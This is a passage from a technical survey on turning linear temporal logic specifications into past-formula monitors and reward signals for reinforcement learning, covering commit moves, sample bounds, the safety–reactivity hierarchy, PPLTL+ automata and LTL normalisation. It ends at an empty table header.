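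A monitor that counts the visits (none, one, more) solves this example, because it can give a reward of 1 after exactly one visit. But for recurrence, even a reward on the product needs care. Suppose a robot must visit a ward infinitely often. From the hall it can rest or go to the ward, and from the ward it can only return to the hall. If only the ward earns a reward, the average again depends on how often the robot visits. If both places earn 1 because together they form an accepting end component, a robot that rests in the hall forever has an average of 1 even though it violates the requirement.

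Le and colleagues therefore prescribe one action in each state of such a component, so that a robot following the prescription keeps visiting the whole component, including a hit. Here the robot should go from the hall to the ward and then return. The learner earns 1 at every step inside the component, even without a hit. Once it deviates from the prescription there, the reward drops to 0 permanently.

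Each run now has an average of 1 or 0. This makes the proof short:

- A run with average 1 eventually follows a prescription forever, and so it has infinitely many hits with probability 1. No policy's expected average can exceed its satisfaction probability.
- Given any policy, one can follow it until the run reaches a state with a prescription, and obey the prescription from then on. Runs that satisfy the property reach such a state with probability 1, so the new policy's average is at least the old policy's satisfaction probability.

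The best average therefore equals the best satisfaction probability. A robot that rests once in the hall and then shuttles back and forth forever satisfies the requirement but has an average of 0. This is harmless because a maximising policy never needs to behave that way. If a policy's average is within ε of the best average, its satisfaction probability is also within ε of the best.

Writing down the prescriptions requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The reward then needs only the monitor's states and one extra state for "has deviated".

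If the possible transitions are unknown, the reward must keep a record of those that have occurred. It computes the prescriptions from that record and disregards earlier deviations whenever a new transition appears. If a component only seems to be closed, a run that follows the component's prescription forever will eventually leave it with probability 1. The record can require a lot of memory. With four environment states, two monitor states and two actions, the product has 64 conceivable transitions, and so up to 2⁶⁴ different records.

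To learn from this reward, Le and colleagues solve the series of discounted problems mentioned earlier. Their theorem is that, with probability 1, all policies from some stage on are exactly optimal, which is stronger than *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* suggests. This holds if the program for the discounted problems returns deterministic policies, since there are finitely many of those. A program that left a small, shrinking chance of a wrong action could approach the optimal value without ever reaching it.

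### When the plain average is enough

The reward that Le and colleagues construct penalizes a deviation forever, so a learner that deviates needs a new episode. For a robot that has only one endless run, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) studies *communicating* environments, where some policy can reach any state from any other.

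If the product itself is communicating, maximising the average of the plain signal is enough. The best possible average g is then the same from every state. The expected average of a stationary policy is a weighted mean of the averages in the regions where its runs can end up, and none of these averages exceeds g. A maximising policy therefore has average g in every such region. If hits are possible, g is positive, so hits recur with probability 1. If FG p is achievable, g is 1, and these regions contain no misses.

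In every example where the average reward misled the learner, the learner faced a gamble it could not undo. For persistence, though, a policy must reach the maximum average exactly. A policy that misses p once every thousand steps has an average reward of 0.999 but satisfies FG p with probability 0.

The product of a communicating environment and a monitor may not be communicating, because the monitor may have states that it cannot leave. Kazemi and colleagues solve this for *absolute liveness* properties, which a trace satisfies whenever one of its suffixes does. A monitor for such a property can therefore restart after a failed attempt. They construct rewards that keep the product communicating and report that their learner reliably finds optimal policies without resets, including in cases where earlier methods fail. The method can also maximise a second, ordinary average reward among the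 policies that are optimal for the property.

GF a and FG a are absolute liveness properties, but the ward robot's main requirement is not. The trace {r}, ∅, ∅, … violates the requirement because its request stays open forever, but the suffix starting at position 1 satisfies it because it contains no request.

### A commit move for persistence

The repairs so far are mostly for recurrence. For persistence, one can use the second copy of the monitor that De Giacomo and colleagues add. Jumping into it is an extra move, by which the policy commits itself to having no more misses. For "from some step on, no request is ever open", the idle/pending monitor becomes:

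| Current state | New signal | Next on ∅ | Next on {r} | Next on {a} or {r, a} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *idle* | 0 | *idle* | *pending* | *idle* |
| *pending* | 0 | *pending* | *pending* | *idle* |
| *committed* | 1 | *committed* | *failed* | *committed* |
| *failed* | 0 | *failed* | *failed* | *failed* |

Whenever the next state would be *idle*, the policy may choose *committed* instead. It can do this only once, and any later miss makes the run fail. The new signal has infinitely many hits exactly when the run commits and then has no more misses, so a method for recurrence applies.

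If the new signal has infinitely many hits, the trace satisfies the original requirement. Conversely, every trace that satisfies the requirement has only finitely many misses, so a policy with access to the future could commit right after the last miss, if there is one. An actual policy has to choose when to commit without that information.

Guessing can make the robot fail if an opponent decides when requests arrive. Suppose the robot needs one step to answer a request, and the opponent sends no requests until the robot commits, then sends one and no more after that. The trace satisfies the requirement, but the robot has failed. If the robot never commits, the trace also satisfies the requirement, and the new signal is 0 throughout.

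Unlike an opponent's moves, an MDP's transition probabilities don't depend on the commitment, so the policy can wait to commit until its run has entered the end component where it will stay. If misses recur there, the run would have failed anyway. Committing is safe if there are none, so waiting doesn't lower the probability of success.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove this with a game between two automata. At some point, the player with the original automaton announces which transitions will recur forever. The player with the new automaton then commits at the first opportunity.

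The argument requires a finite product. Suppose a miss occurs at each step t ≥ 1 with probability 1/(t + 1)², independently of all other steps. Then, with probability 1, there are only finitely many misses. But a robot whose commitment takes effect at step t succeeds with probability t/(t + 1), which is 0.99 at step 99 and always less than 1.

Even in a finite product, the move makes learning harder. As Bozkurt and colleagues note, a learner that commits too early has to wait for the next episode to guess again. Committed runs also produce hits before they fail. On the busy ward, a robot that commits at once and always tries misses with probability 0.02 at each step. If every hit stops the run with probability 1 − ζ, its score is (1 − ζ)/(1 − 0.98ζ). A robot that leaves for the storeroom and commits on arrival scores 0.7. With ζ = 0.9, the first robot scores higher, at 0.85, although it is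 certain to fail. With ζ = 0.99, its score drops to 0.34.

One can also avoid the commit move by letting the run continue with probability ζ after each miss, and maximising the probability that it never stops. With M misses, this probability is ζᴹ, which is 0 if M is infinite and tends to 1 as ζ does if M is finite. The robot that stays on the ward now scores 0 for every ζ < 1. However, this method instead undervalues runs with finitely many misses, since a run with 20 misses scores only 0.82 when ζ is 0.99.

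### How many samples recurrence needs

No algorithm can learn GF a to a given accuracy within a number of samples that depends only on the accuracy and the size of the environment. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) determines what else the learner has to know. It studies how to maximise the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, while visiting a second set infinitely often with at least a given probability. For example, a robot might have to keep serving its locations and keep returning to its charger.

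The learner may sample the result of any action in any state. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs about

1/p + B/ε²

samples for each state and action to come within ε of the best policy and of the required probability. B is a bound on the expected time before a run settles into the states that it will keep visiting, for any stationary policy without randomisation. The number p is a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities inside end components. With B = 100, ε = 0.05 and p = 0.001, the formula gives 41,000. With p = 10⁻⁶ it gives about a million. An earlier bound for the problem without the second set, by Voloshin and others (2022), has a term S²B/ε⁴ for S states, which is already 1.6 billion for ten states with the same B and ε.

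The algorithm uses the samples to find the maximal end components. It then treats each one as a single state with an extra action for staying there forever, and solves the smaller model as an average-reward problem.

Wagner and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. In their example for the term 1/p, one action leads to infinitely many hits with probability 1/2, and another leads to repeated attempts that each produce a hit with probability β. The first action is best if β is 0, but if β is positive, however small, the repeated attempts produce infinitely many hits with probability 1, so the second is best. If β is known only to be either 0 or at least p, the learner needs about 1/p samples to find out which. The distinction hardly matters for an average reward, because a tiny β changes the average only slightly.

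If B and p are unknown, the learner can run the algorithm repeatedly, using more samples and more cautious guesses for B and p each time. Its policies then approach the best one with probability 1, but there is no bound on how long this takes.

The second requirement also changes the kind of policy the robot needs. If the two sets can only be visited in turn, a policy that always takes the same action in the same state may keep returning to one set and never reach the other. Wagner and colleagues show that one extra bit recording which set the run visited last is enough when combined with a single random choice at the start between two such policies.

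### When the robot cannot see the state

All these methods assume that the learner observes the state of the environment. If it only receives partial information, it must use a *belief*, a probability for each state the environment might be in. For recurrence, no algorithm can then decide in general whether some policy has a positive chance of success. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) relies on the fact that an algorithm can still decide whether some policy succeeds with probability 1. The answer depends only on which states are possible, not on their probabilities.

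Zhou and colleagues define the reward for a belief as the largest total probability of a group of possible states from which a single policy is certain to succeed. They require a single policy because a reward that considers each state separately can be too optimistic. Suppose two equally likely states look the same, and the robot succeeds from the first only by going left and from the second only by going right. Considering each state separately gives this belief a reward of 1, which no policy can achieve, while the reward of Zhou and colleagues is 0.5.

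In a small test, the task was to visit either of two states infinitely often and never enter two others. The satisfaction probability computed with the optimistic reward was 1, but the resulting policy satisfied the task with probability 0. Under the policy obtained with the new reward, the robot has a 0.8 probability of reaching a state from which it is certain to succeed, so the task is satisfied with probability at least 0.8.

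Zhou and colleagues then tried larger problems, in which the planner is given the model instead of having to learn it. The table gives the satisfaction probabilities they report for recurrence and persistence tasks.

| Task | Environment | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a goal infinitely often, avoid traps | 50 × 50 grid | 0.530 |
| | 100 × 100 grid | 0.308 |
| | 120 × 120 grid | 0.058 |
| Reach a location and stay there | First hallway | 0.707 |
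| | Second hallway | 0.464 |
| Find a good rock and stay there | 4 × 4 grid | 0.469 |
| | 5 × 5 grid | 0.455 |
| | 7 × 7 grid | 0.003 |

The low figures for the largest environments may be due as much to the search as to the tasks. The planner was also tested on the same grids with the task of reaching the goal just once while avoiding traps. This task is easier, since any run that visits the goal infinitely often also visits it once. The paper states this implication in reverse. Yet the planner reached only 0.334, 0.272 and 0.000, which is lower than its result for the harder task on every grid. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the larger automaton for the easier task, which makes the product larger and requires a deeper search.

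## Obligation and reactivity properties, which combine several past formulas

A specification usually lists several requirements, each with its own past formula. If two of them belong to the same class, one past formula can replace both. Manna and Pnueli give the rules:

| Class | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | G p ∧ G q ≡ G(p ∧ q) | G p ∨ G q ≡ G(H p ∨ H q) |
| Guarantee | F p ∧ F q ≡ F(O p ∧ O q) | F p ∨ F q ≡ F(p ∨ q) |
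| Recurrence | GF p ∧ GF q ≡ GF(q ∧ Y((¬q) S p)) | GF p ∨ GF q ≡ GF(p ∨ q) |
| Persistence | FG p ∧ FG q ≡ FG(p ∧ q) | FG p ∨ FG q ≡ FG(q ∨ Y(p S (p ∧ ¬q))) |

Let b and c be the signals of p and q. The signal of p ∧ q is the smaller of b_t and c_t at each step t, so it has a miss at exactly the steps where b or c does. It has no misses if and only if b and c have none, and finitely many if and only if both do. These are the "and" rules for safety and persistence. The signal of p ∨ q is the larger of the two values, so it has a hit at exactly the steps where b or c does. This gives the "or" rules for guarantee and recurrence.

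In the other four cases, the step-by-step minimum or maximum is wrong. If b is 1 0 1 0 … and c is 0 1 0 1 …, the maximum is always 1, although neither p nor q holds from any point on. The minimum is always 0, although both hold infinitely often. The merged formula therefore needs some memory:

- For G p ∨ G q, it remembers whether p and q have ever failed, and becomes false once both have.
- For F p ∧ F q, it remembers whether p and q have ever held, and becomes true once both have.
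- For GF p ∧ GF q, it remembers whether p has held since the last q.
- For FG p ∨ FG q, it checks p whenever q fails. The check succeeds if p has held at every step from the previous failure of q up to the step before this one. If q fails infinitely often and the checks succeed from some point on, they cover every later step, so p holds from then on.

### Patrolling two sites

The proof of the normal forms already used the rule for GF p ∧ GF q. For example, a robot might have to keep visiting both the pharmacy (p) and the quarantine room (q), with a corridor between them.

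| Position | Location | p ∧ q | p ∨ q | (¬q) S p | q ∧ Y((¬q) S p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pharmacy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | corridor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | quarantine room | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | pharmacy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | corridor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | quarantine room | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The merged signal has one hit per round trip. If the robot stayed in the quarantine room from position 6 on, p ∨ q would be 1 at every step, but the merged signal would have no further hits. Swapping p and q in the formula moves the hits to the pharmacy but does not change the limit superior.

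De Giacomo and colleagues do the same with automata. They run both monitors and add one bit that records which site the robot has to visit next. The bit flips when the robot gets there. With more sites, a pointer that goes through them in turn can replace the bit.

The construction for "or" also runs both monitors side by side. A smaller automaton would pick one monitor at the start and ignore the other, but this can fail in an MDP. Suppose the first step locks one of two sites for good, each with probability 1/2. A robot that waits to see which site is still open can satisfy GF p ∨ GF q with probability 1, but a policy that has to pick a monitor before the first step succeeds with probability 1/2.

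### Obligation properties

Combining different classes can lead outside all of them. Suppose that if the fire alarm (f) ever sounds, the robot must be in its dock (d) at that step or later. This is F f → F(d ∧ O f), or equivalently

G ¬f ∨ F(d ∧ O f).

It is not a safety property, because the robot can still dock after any alarm. It is not a guarantee property either, because a trace without alarms satisfies it, but no prefix of that trace rules out a later alarm that the robot ignores. Manna and Pnueli call a formula of the form G p ∨ F q a *simple obligation*. The obligation class consists of all Boolean combinations of safety and guarantee properties, each of which can be written as a conjunction of simple obligations.

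One past formula is still enough if we put GF in front of it:

G p ∨ F q ≡ GF(H p ∨ O q).

This follows from the earlier equivalences G p ≡ GF H p and F q ≡ GF O q, together with the "or" rule for recurrence. FG can also replace GF, because H p and O q each change value at most once.

The signal of H p ∨ O q changes at most twice, once more than a latched signal can. It can fall once, when p first fails, and rise once, when q first holds. For the alarm rule on ∅, {f}, ∅, {d}, ∅, … the signal is 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …

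The signal for a conjunction of n simple obligations is (H p₁ ∨ O q₁) ∧ … ∧ (H pₙ ∨ O qₙ), which can rise at most n times. Manna and Pnueli note that each additional conjunct allows new properties. For example, a second rule might say that if a leak (l) ever occurs, the robot must call maintenance (m) at that step or later. No single formula G p ∨ F q can express both rules. Suppose one did. If the alarm sounds and the robot never docks, the first rule is broken, so p must fail at some step. If the robot instead docks after that step and nothing more happens, both rules are satisfied even though p has failed, so q must hold at some step. If a leak occurs after q has held and the robot never calls maintenance, F q is still true, but the robot has broken the second rule.

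### Signals that settle

**An LTL property is an obligation property if and only if some past formula has a signal that settles on every trace, at 1 if the trace has the property and at 0 otherwise.**

The signal just given for a conjunction of simple obligations settles, because each conjunct changes at most twice. Conversely, suppose the signal of p settles at the truth value of a property. The signal's limit superior and limit inferior then both equal that value, so GF p and FG p both express the property, and it is both a recurrence and a persistence property. Manna and Pnueli state that the obligation properties are exactly those in both classes, so the property is an obligation property.

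They give no proof, but one follows from their facts about cycles. Take a deterministic automaton for a property in both classes, and divide its states into *components*, the largest sets of states that can all reach one another. Because the property is a recurrence property, every cycle that contains a good cycle is good, and dually, because it is a persistence property, every cycle that contains a bad cycle is bad. If a component had both a good and a bad cycle, the cycle through the whole component would be both good and bad, which is impossible. So each component has only good cycles or only bad ones. *An Effective Decision Procedure for Linear Arithmetic with Integer and Real Variables* proves this for automata that accept by visiting a set of states infinitely often, and calls automata with such components "inherently weak".

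Let the signal be 1 in components with good cycles and 0 elsewhere. A run cannot return to a component it has left, so the signal changes at most as many times as there are components. "The signal has changed at least j times so far" is a past formula that stays true once it becomes true. The number of changes determines the final value of the signal, so the property is a Boolean combination of guarantee properties.

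For such automata, "infinitely often" and "from some point on" mean the same thing, as *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) points out. Minimizing one with n states takes time proportional to n log n, whereas De Giacomo and colleagues note that minimization can be NP-complete for recurrence and persistence. Obligations are also common in practice. Duret-Lutz and colleagues count at least 262 in a collection of benchmark specifications, more than 27% of the total.

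Whether a signal settles also determines whether a learner can use a plain average. As with latched signals, the long-run average of a signal that settles is its final value, so the expected average equals the satisfaction probability under any policy. By the theorem of Grand-Clément and Petrik, the learner can then also use a discounted sum with γ close enough to 1 in a fixed finite MDP.

Only obligation properties have a past formula whose average equals the truth value on every trace. Suppose p is such a formula, and choose a trace that forever repeats a cycle through every state of one component of p's monitor. The average is the fraction of steps in the cycle with signal 1. It must be 0 or 1, so the signal is constant throughout the component. The same holds for every component, so the signal settles on every trace and the property is an obligation.

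### Strong fairness and a third level

Weak fairness, the earlier condition on schedulers, rules out a program that is always ready from some point on but never runs. It allows a scheduler to ignore a program that is ready only at every other step. *Strong fairness* rules this out too, by requiring that a program that is ready (e) infinitely often also runs (k) infinitely often:

GF e → GF k, or equivalently GF k ∨ FG ¬e.

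A scheduler may therefore skip the program any finite number of times. Manna and Pnueli warn against taking this literally, because no scheduler can find out by waiting whether the program will be ready infinitely often. A sensible scheduler therefore tries to run the program every time it is ready.

No signal of zeros and ones expresses strong fairness through either limit, even if it depends on the whole history. Suppose one did.

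- **Limit superior.** If the program is never ready again after some prefix, the trace is fair, so the signal must have another hit. Wait for that hit, then make the program ready for one step without running it. Repeating this forever produces infinitely many hits, but the program is ready infinitely often and never runs.
- **Limit inferior.** If the program is ready at every later step but never runs again, the trace is unfair, so the signal must have another miss. Wait for that miss, then run the program for one step. Repeating this forever produces infinitely many misses, although the program runs infinitely often.

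Three levels are enough to express fairness: 2 when the program runs, 1 when it is ready but doesn't run, and 0 otherwise. The trace is fair exactly when the highest level that occurs infinitely often is even.

| What happens | Levels | Highest level infinitely often | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program is never ready. | 0 0 0 0 … | 0 | yes |
| It is ready three times, then never again. | 1 1 1 0 0 0 … | 0 | yes |
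| It is ready at every other step and never runs. | 1 0 1 0 … | 1 | no |
| It runs three times, then is ready at every other step but never runs. | 2 2 2 1 0 1 0 … | 1 | no |
| It keeps running at every fourth step. | 1 0 1 2 1 0 1 2 … | 2 | yes |

Any formula GF p ∨ FG q works the same way, with level 2 when p holds, 1 when neither p nor q holds, and 0 when only q holds. Recurrence (GF p) needs only level 2 when p holds and level 1 when it fails, and persistence (FG q) needs only level 0 when q holds and level 1 when it fails.

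The highest level seen infinitely often is the limit superior of the levels. Comparing it with a threshold would give only a recurrence property. The extra power comes from treating the levels alternately as good and bad, which is also why a learner cannot add them up. For example, a program that is always ready but never runs has an average level of 1, and one that is never ready has an average of 0, but only the second trace is fair.

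In a finite MDP, an end component is accepting if its highest level is even. The maximum probability of satisfying the property is again the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component.

### Every LTL property is a reactivity property

The *reactivity* class consists of all Boolean combinations of recurrence and persistence properties. By the 1985 result that begins the proof of the normal forms, every LTL formula is equivalent to a conjunction of formulas GF p ∨ FG q, so **every LTL property is a reactivity property**. Manna and Pnueli note that no fixed number of conjuncts is enough for all formulas.

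Consider strong fairness for two programs, with facts e₁ and k₁ for one and e₂ and k₂ for the other. With one program, the current letter determined the level. This no longer works, even if only one of the four facts holds at a time:

- If e₁ and k₁ recur, the trace is fair, but if only e₁ recurs, it is not. So k₁ needs a higher level than e₁.
- If e₂ recurs as well but k₂ does not, the trace is unfair, so e₂ needs a higher level than k₁.
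- By the same argument with the programs exchanged, k₂ must be above e₂, and e₁ above k₂.

Together these put e₁ above itself. A priority signal for this requirement therefore has to depend on the order in which things happened.

### PPLTL+ and its product of monitors

Aminof and colleagues based a specification language, PPLTL+ (2024), on the reactivity theorem. A PPLTL+ formula is a Boolean combination of past formulas, each preceded by a quantifier over prefixes. The four quantifiers are ∀ (all prefixes), ∃ (some prefix), ∀∃ (infinitely many) and ∃∀ (all but finitely many), which correspond to G, F, GF and FG. By the reactivity theorem, PPLTL+ can express every LTL property, and it can express no others because past operators add no expressive power at position 0.

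To build an automaton for a PPLTL+ formula, one first moves all negations into the past formulas. The construction then has four steps:

1. Build a monitor for each quantified past formula.
2. Latch the monitors for ∀ and ∃ formulas.
3. Run all the monitors side by side. Call a monitor *marked* when its signal is 1, except that a monitor for an ∃∀ formula is marked when its signal is 0.
4. Replace each quantified formula with the statement "this monitor is marked infinitely often", or with its negation for ∃∀. The result is a Boolean test on the set of monitors that are marked infinitely often.

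For GF p ∨ FG q, the test is "1 or not 2", where 1 and 2 stand for the two monitors. For the two programs, each of the four facts has a monitor, which is marked when the fact holds, and the test is

(k₁ ∨ ¬e₁) ∧ (k₂ ∨ ¬e₂).

If e₁, k₁ and e₂ recur but k₂ does not, the second bracket is false and the test fails.

This works because every part of the formula is now a statement about what recurs. Such a condition is called an *Emerson–Lei condition*, after E. Allen Emerson and Chin-Laung Lei. The monitors are already deterministic, so the construction avoids the difficult step of determinizing an automaton on infinite traces.

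### From a Boolean test to priorities

To turn the test into a priority signal, Aminof and colleagues keep a list of the monitors, with the most recently marked ones first. Whenever one or more monitors are marked, X is the set of all monitors from the front of the list up to and including the marked one furthest back. The level is 2|X| if X passes the test and 2|X| − 1 if it fails. The marked monitors then move to the front.

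In the procedure for the two programs, the facts e₁, k₁ and e₂ alternate for six steps, and after that only e₁ and k₁ alternate.

| Step | Marked | List before the step | X | Test | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | e₁ | e₁ k₁ e₂ k₂ | {e₁} | fails | 1 |
| 1 | k₁ | e₁ k₁ e₂ k₂ | {e₁, k₁} | passes | 4 |
| 2 | e₂ | k₁ e₁ e₂ k₂ | {k₁, e₁, e₂} | fails | 5 |
| 3 | e₁ | e₂ k₁ e₁ k₂ | {e₂, k₁, e₁} | fails | 5 |
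| 4 | k₁ | e₁ e₂ k₁ k₂ | {e₁, e₂, k₁} | fails | 5 |
| 5 | e₂ | k₁ e₁ e₂ k₂ | {k₁, e₁, e₂} | fails | 5 |
| 6 | e₁ | e₂ k₁ e₁ k₂ | {e₂, k₁, e₁} | fails | 5 |
| 7 | k₁ | e₁ e₂ k₁ k₂ | {e₁, e₂, k₁} | fails | 5 |
| 8 | e₁ | k₁ e₁ e₂ k₂ | {k₁, e₁} | passes | 4 |
| 9 | k₁ | e₁ k₁ e₂ k₂ | {e₁, k₁} | passes | 4 |

Once e₂ stops recurring, it drops behind e₁ and k₁, and the level stays at 4. If all three facts had kept recurring in turn, the level would have stayed at 5, which is odd, and the second program would never have run.

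In general, let R be the set of monitors that are marked infinitely often. After some point, only members of R are marked and all of R is at the front of the list, so X is always a subset of R. The last member of R stays in its place until it is marked, and at that step X is all of R. This happens infinitely often, so the highest recurring level is 2|R| or 2|R| − 1, depending on whether R passes the test.

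With k monitors, the list has k! possible orders. Aminof and colleagues also store a position in the list, so their priority automaton has 2k levels and **k!·k times as many states as the product of the monitors**. This factor is 96 for four monitors and about 36 million for ten. Since the marked monitors and the list determine the position, omitting it would reduce the factor to k!.

The definition doesn't cover steps at which no monitor is marked. If the property is just FG p, every trace that satisfies it eventually has only such steps. The same rule works if X is taken to be empty at these steps, which gives level 0 or −1.

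Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis*, avoid the lists and work with the Boolean test directly. They also simplify the test by using the fact that latched signals settle. One of their examples is

(GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G d) ∨ (FG ¬b ∧ F c).

The values of H d and O c can change only once each. After the last change, one can replace G d and F c with "true" or "false":

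| d has always held | c has occurred | What remains to be satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | GF a ∧ GF b |
| yes | yes | (GF a ∧ GF b) ∨ FG ¬b |
| no | yes | FG ¬b |
| no | no | nothing can satisfy the formula unless c occurs |

Only the recurrence and persistence parts then have to enter the test.

### One signal after all, with commit moves

For MDPs, De Giacomo and colleagues reduce any LTL property to a single signal of zeros and ones whose limit superior decides success, so they need neither priorities nor Emerson–Lei conditions. They use the commit move to turn each persistence part into a recurrence condition, then combine all the parts by running monitors side by side for "or" and adding the alternating bit for "and".

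For strong fairness, this signal is 1 when the program runs, and at every step after the policy has committed to "never ready again", as long as that remains true. This doesn't contradict the proof that no such signal exists, because that proof covers only signals determined by the trace alone, and this signal also depends on the policy's commit moves. As before, having to commit does not lower the best satisfaction probability in a finite MDP.

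If many persistence parts could commit at the same step, the policy would have up to 2⁴² choices for 42 parts. De Giacomo and colleagues let the parts take turns instead. The policy then has at most two options at a time, but the automaton has 42 times as many states.

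## What it costs to turn a future formula into past form

People usually write requirements about the future, such as "after a fire alarm, the robot eventually stays in its dock for good", but a monitor evaluates formulas about the past. One can convert common patterns by hand, as in the earlier table. A tool that accepts any LTL formula needs a general method, and the known methods differ enormously in how long the resulting formula can get.

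### Finding the class

It helps to know the class first, because a requirement in one of the four basic classes needs only one past formula. A quick test looks at the syntax. Move all negations inwards until they stand directly in front of basic facts, and then compare the formula with these shapes, where "and" and "or" may occur anywhere:

| Class | Shape of the formula |
|---|---|
| Safety | uses only X, G and W |
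| Guarantee | uses only X, F and U |
| Recurrence | applies X, G and W to guarantee formulas |
| Persistence | applies X, F and U to safety formulas |

An LTL property belongs to a class if and only if some formula of the shape for that class expresses it. Esparza and colleagues trace this result to a 1992 paper by Chang, Manna and Pnueli. But a given formula for the property may have a different shape. For example, G p ∨ (p U q) expresses a safety property but does not have the shape for safety.

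An exact test has to consider the traces. Spot offers both kinds of test and translates formulas into automata for the exact one. To test for recurrence, for example, one can build a deterministic automaton and check that every cycle containing a good cycle is good, as in the proof of the normal forms. This automaton may need a number of states doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

An exact test for safety, guarantee, recurrence or persistence is at least as hard as testing whether a formula is satisfiable. Let φ be any formula and x a fact that does not appear in it. If no trace satisfies φ, then φ ∧ GF x is false everywhere and belongs to every class. If some trace satisfies φ, then φ ∧ GF x is not a persistence property, by the same argument as for GF a, so it is not a safety or guarantee property either. Using FG x instead gives the same result for recurrence. Satisfiability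 is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. All known algorithms for such problems need exponential time in the worst case.

### The detour through automata

The last step of Zuck's proof, which turns regular expressions back into a formula, has a *non-elementary* blow-up, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the length of the result. Esparza and colleagues report that no better bound is known for the later proofs by Reynolds and Guelev, which avoid automata. However, nobody had shown that such growth is necessary.

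Combining several newer results gives a bound that is a fixed tower of six exponentials. The construction builds a deterministic automaton (two exponentials), makes it counter-free (one more), and translates it into a formula with future operators (another three). The resulting formula usefully has the form of the smallest class that contains the property, but the bound is hardly practical.

### Guessing what recurs and what persists

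The 2024 method of Esparza and colleagues works directly on the formula. Its output still contains future operators, but their nesting is simpler because it switches at most once between the pair F, U and the pair G, W, going from the outside of the formula inwards.

Consider FG(m U a), which means that from some point on, the robot always keeps moving until its next answer. This formula switches twice, from F to G and from G to U. If there are infinitely many answers, another answer always follows, so we can replace m U a with m W a. If there are only finitely many, m U a is false after the last one and the whole formula fails. Therefore

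FG(m U a) ≡ GF a ∧ FG(m W a).

By a similar argument, GF(m W a) ≡ GF(m U a) ∨ FG m.

The general method makes such case distinctions for all operators at once. It guesses a set M of statements GF χ, each about the right-hand side χ of some U in the formula, and a set N of statements FG χ, each about the left-hand side χ of some W. Here F χ counts as "true U χ" and G χ as "χ W false". For each guess, the method writes down a simplified version of the formula together with a check of every guessed statement. The final result is the disjunction over all guesses. The simplifications are as follows:

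- When checking a statement FG ψ, replace χ₁ U χ₂ inside ψ with χ₁ W χ₂ if M contains GF χ₂, and with "false" otherwise.
- When checking a statement GF ψ, replace χ₁ W χ₂ inside ψ with "true" if N contains FG χ₁, and with χ₁ U χ₂ otherwise.
- In the original formula, replace χ₁ W χ₂ with χ₁ U (χ₂ ∨ G χ₁′), where χ₁′ is χ₁ simplified as in an FG check.

The last replacement works because χ₁ and χ₁′ agree from some point on. If χ₁ always holds, it holds up to that point, and χ₁′ holds from there on.

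Let f mean that the fire alarm sounds and d that the robot is in its dock. The requirement at the start of this section is G(¬f ∨ FG d), which has a G nested inside an F, itself inside another G. We have to guess whether each of three statements is true: GF(G d) for the F, FG d for the inner G, and FG(¬f ∨ FG d) for the outer G. Each is either true or false, so there are eight possible guesses.

If M contains GF(G d), then ¬f ∨ FG d simplifies to true, so the formula becomes (¬f ∨ FG d) U G true, which holds immediately. The check of GF(G d) becomes GF true if N contains FG d and GF false otherwise, so N must contain FG d. Checking FG d then leaves the condition FG d.

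If M is empty, the simplified version of ¬f ∨ FG d is ¬f, and the formula becomes (¬f ∨ FG d) U G ¬f. Statements in N can only add conditions to this, so the guess with N empty covers the others. The result is

FG d ∨ ((¬f ∨ FG d) U G ¬f).

When FG d is false, the second part reduces to G ¬f. The requirement is therefore equivalent to FG d ∨ G ¬f, which means that the robot eventually docks for good or the alarm never sounds. Since H ¬f can change only once, this is equivalent to FG(O f → d), the past form already found by hand.

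Wrong guesses don't change the result, because the checks reject any guess that contains a false statement, and omitting a true statement only makes the corresponding disjunct harder to satisfy. On every trace, the guess that contains exactly the true statements gives the right answer. The checks use one another's guesses, but this isn't circular because each check depends only on statements about shorter subformulas.

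A formula of length n has at most n such statements and so at most 2ⁿ guesses. Each guess contributes a formula whose length is at most proportional to n², so the whole result has length 2^O(n). This exponential does not make the final automaton triply exponential. As Weinhuber and colleagues explain, there are exponentially many component automata, each of doubly exponential size, and their product has about

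(2^(2^(cn)))^(2^(cn)) = 2^(2^(2cn))

states for some constant c, which is still doubly exponential. They report that Strix and SemML, the programs that have dominated the LTL tracks of the synthesis competition SYNTCOMP in recent years, both use this normal form.

### Rewriting only where necessary

Going through all guesses takes exponential time even if only a small part of the formula needs work. Esparza, Rubio and Sickert (2023), in *A Simple Rewrite System for the Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic*, use six local rules instead. One of them exploits the fact that FG d has the same truth value at every position, so that we can replace it with "true" or "false" throughout. It normalises the dock requirement in one step:

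G(¬f ∨ FG d) ≡ (FG d ∧ G true) ∨ G ¬f.

The difference is greater for the formulas

(…((((a₀ U a₁) W a₂) U a₃) U a₄) … U aₙ),

where only the innermost part, up to a₃, switches too often. There are n − 1 statements to guess for M and one for N, hence 2ⁿ guesses (the paper prints 2ⁿ⁺¹). The rules need two applications, whatever the value of n.

The resulting formula's syntax tree has a proven bound of 4^(7n) nodes, which is over 10⁴² for n = 10. Typical results are much smaller. Esparza and colleagues compared a C++ implementation of the rules with Owl, a tool that uses their earlier method of trying every guess, and gave both programs the same basic simplifications. They tested 1,000 random formulas, specifications from the 2021 synthesis competition, the family above for n up to 200, and a family in which U and W alternate up to ten times. In the table, growth is the size of the syntax tree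 after normalisation divided by its size before.

| Formulas | Mean growth, rules | Mean growth, Owl | Worst growth, rules | Worst growth, Owl | Time in ms, rules | Time in ms, Owl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
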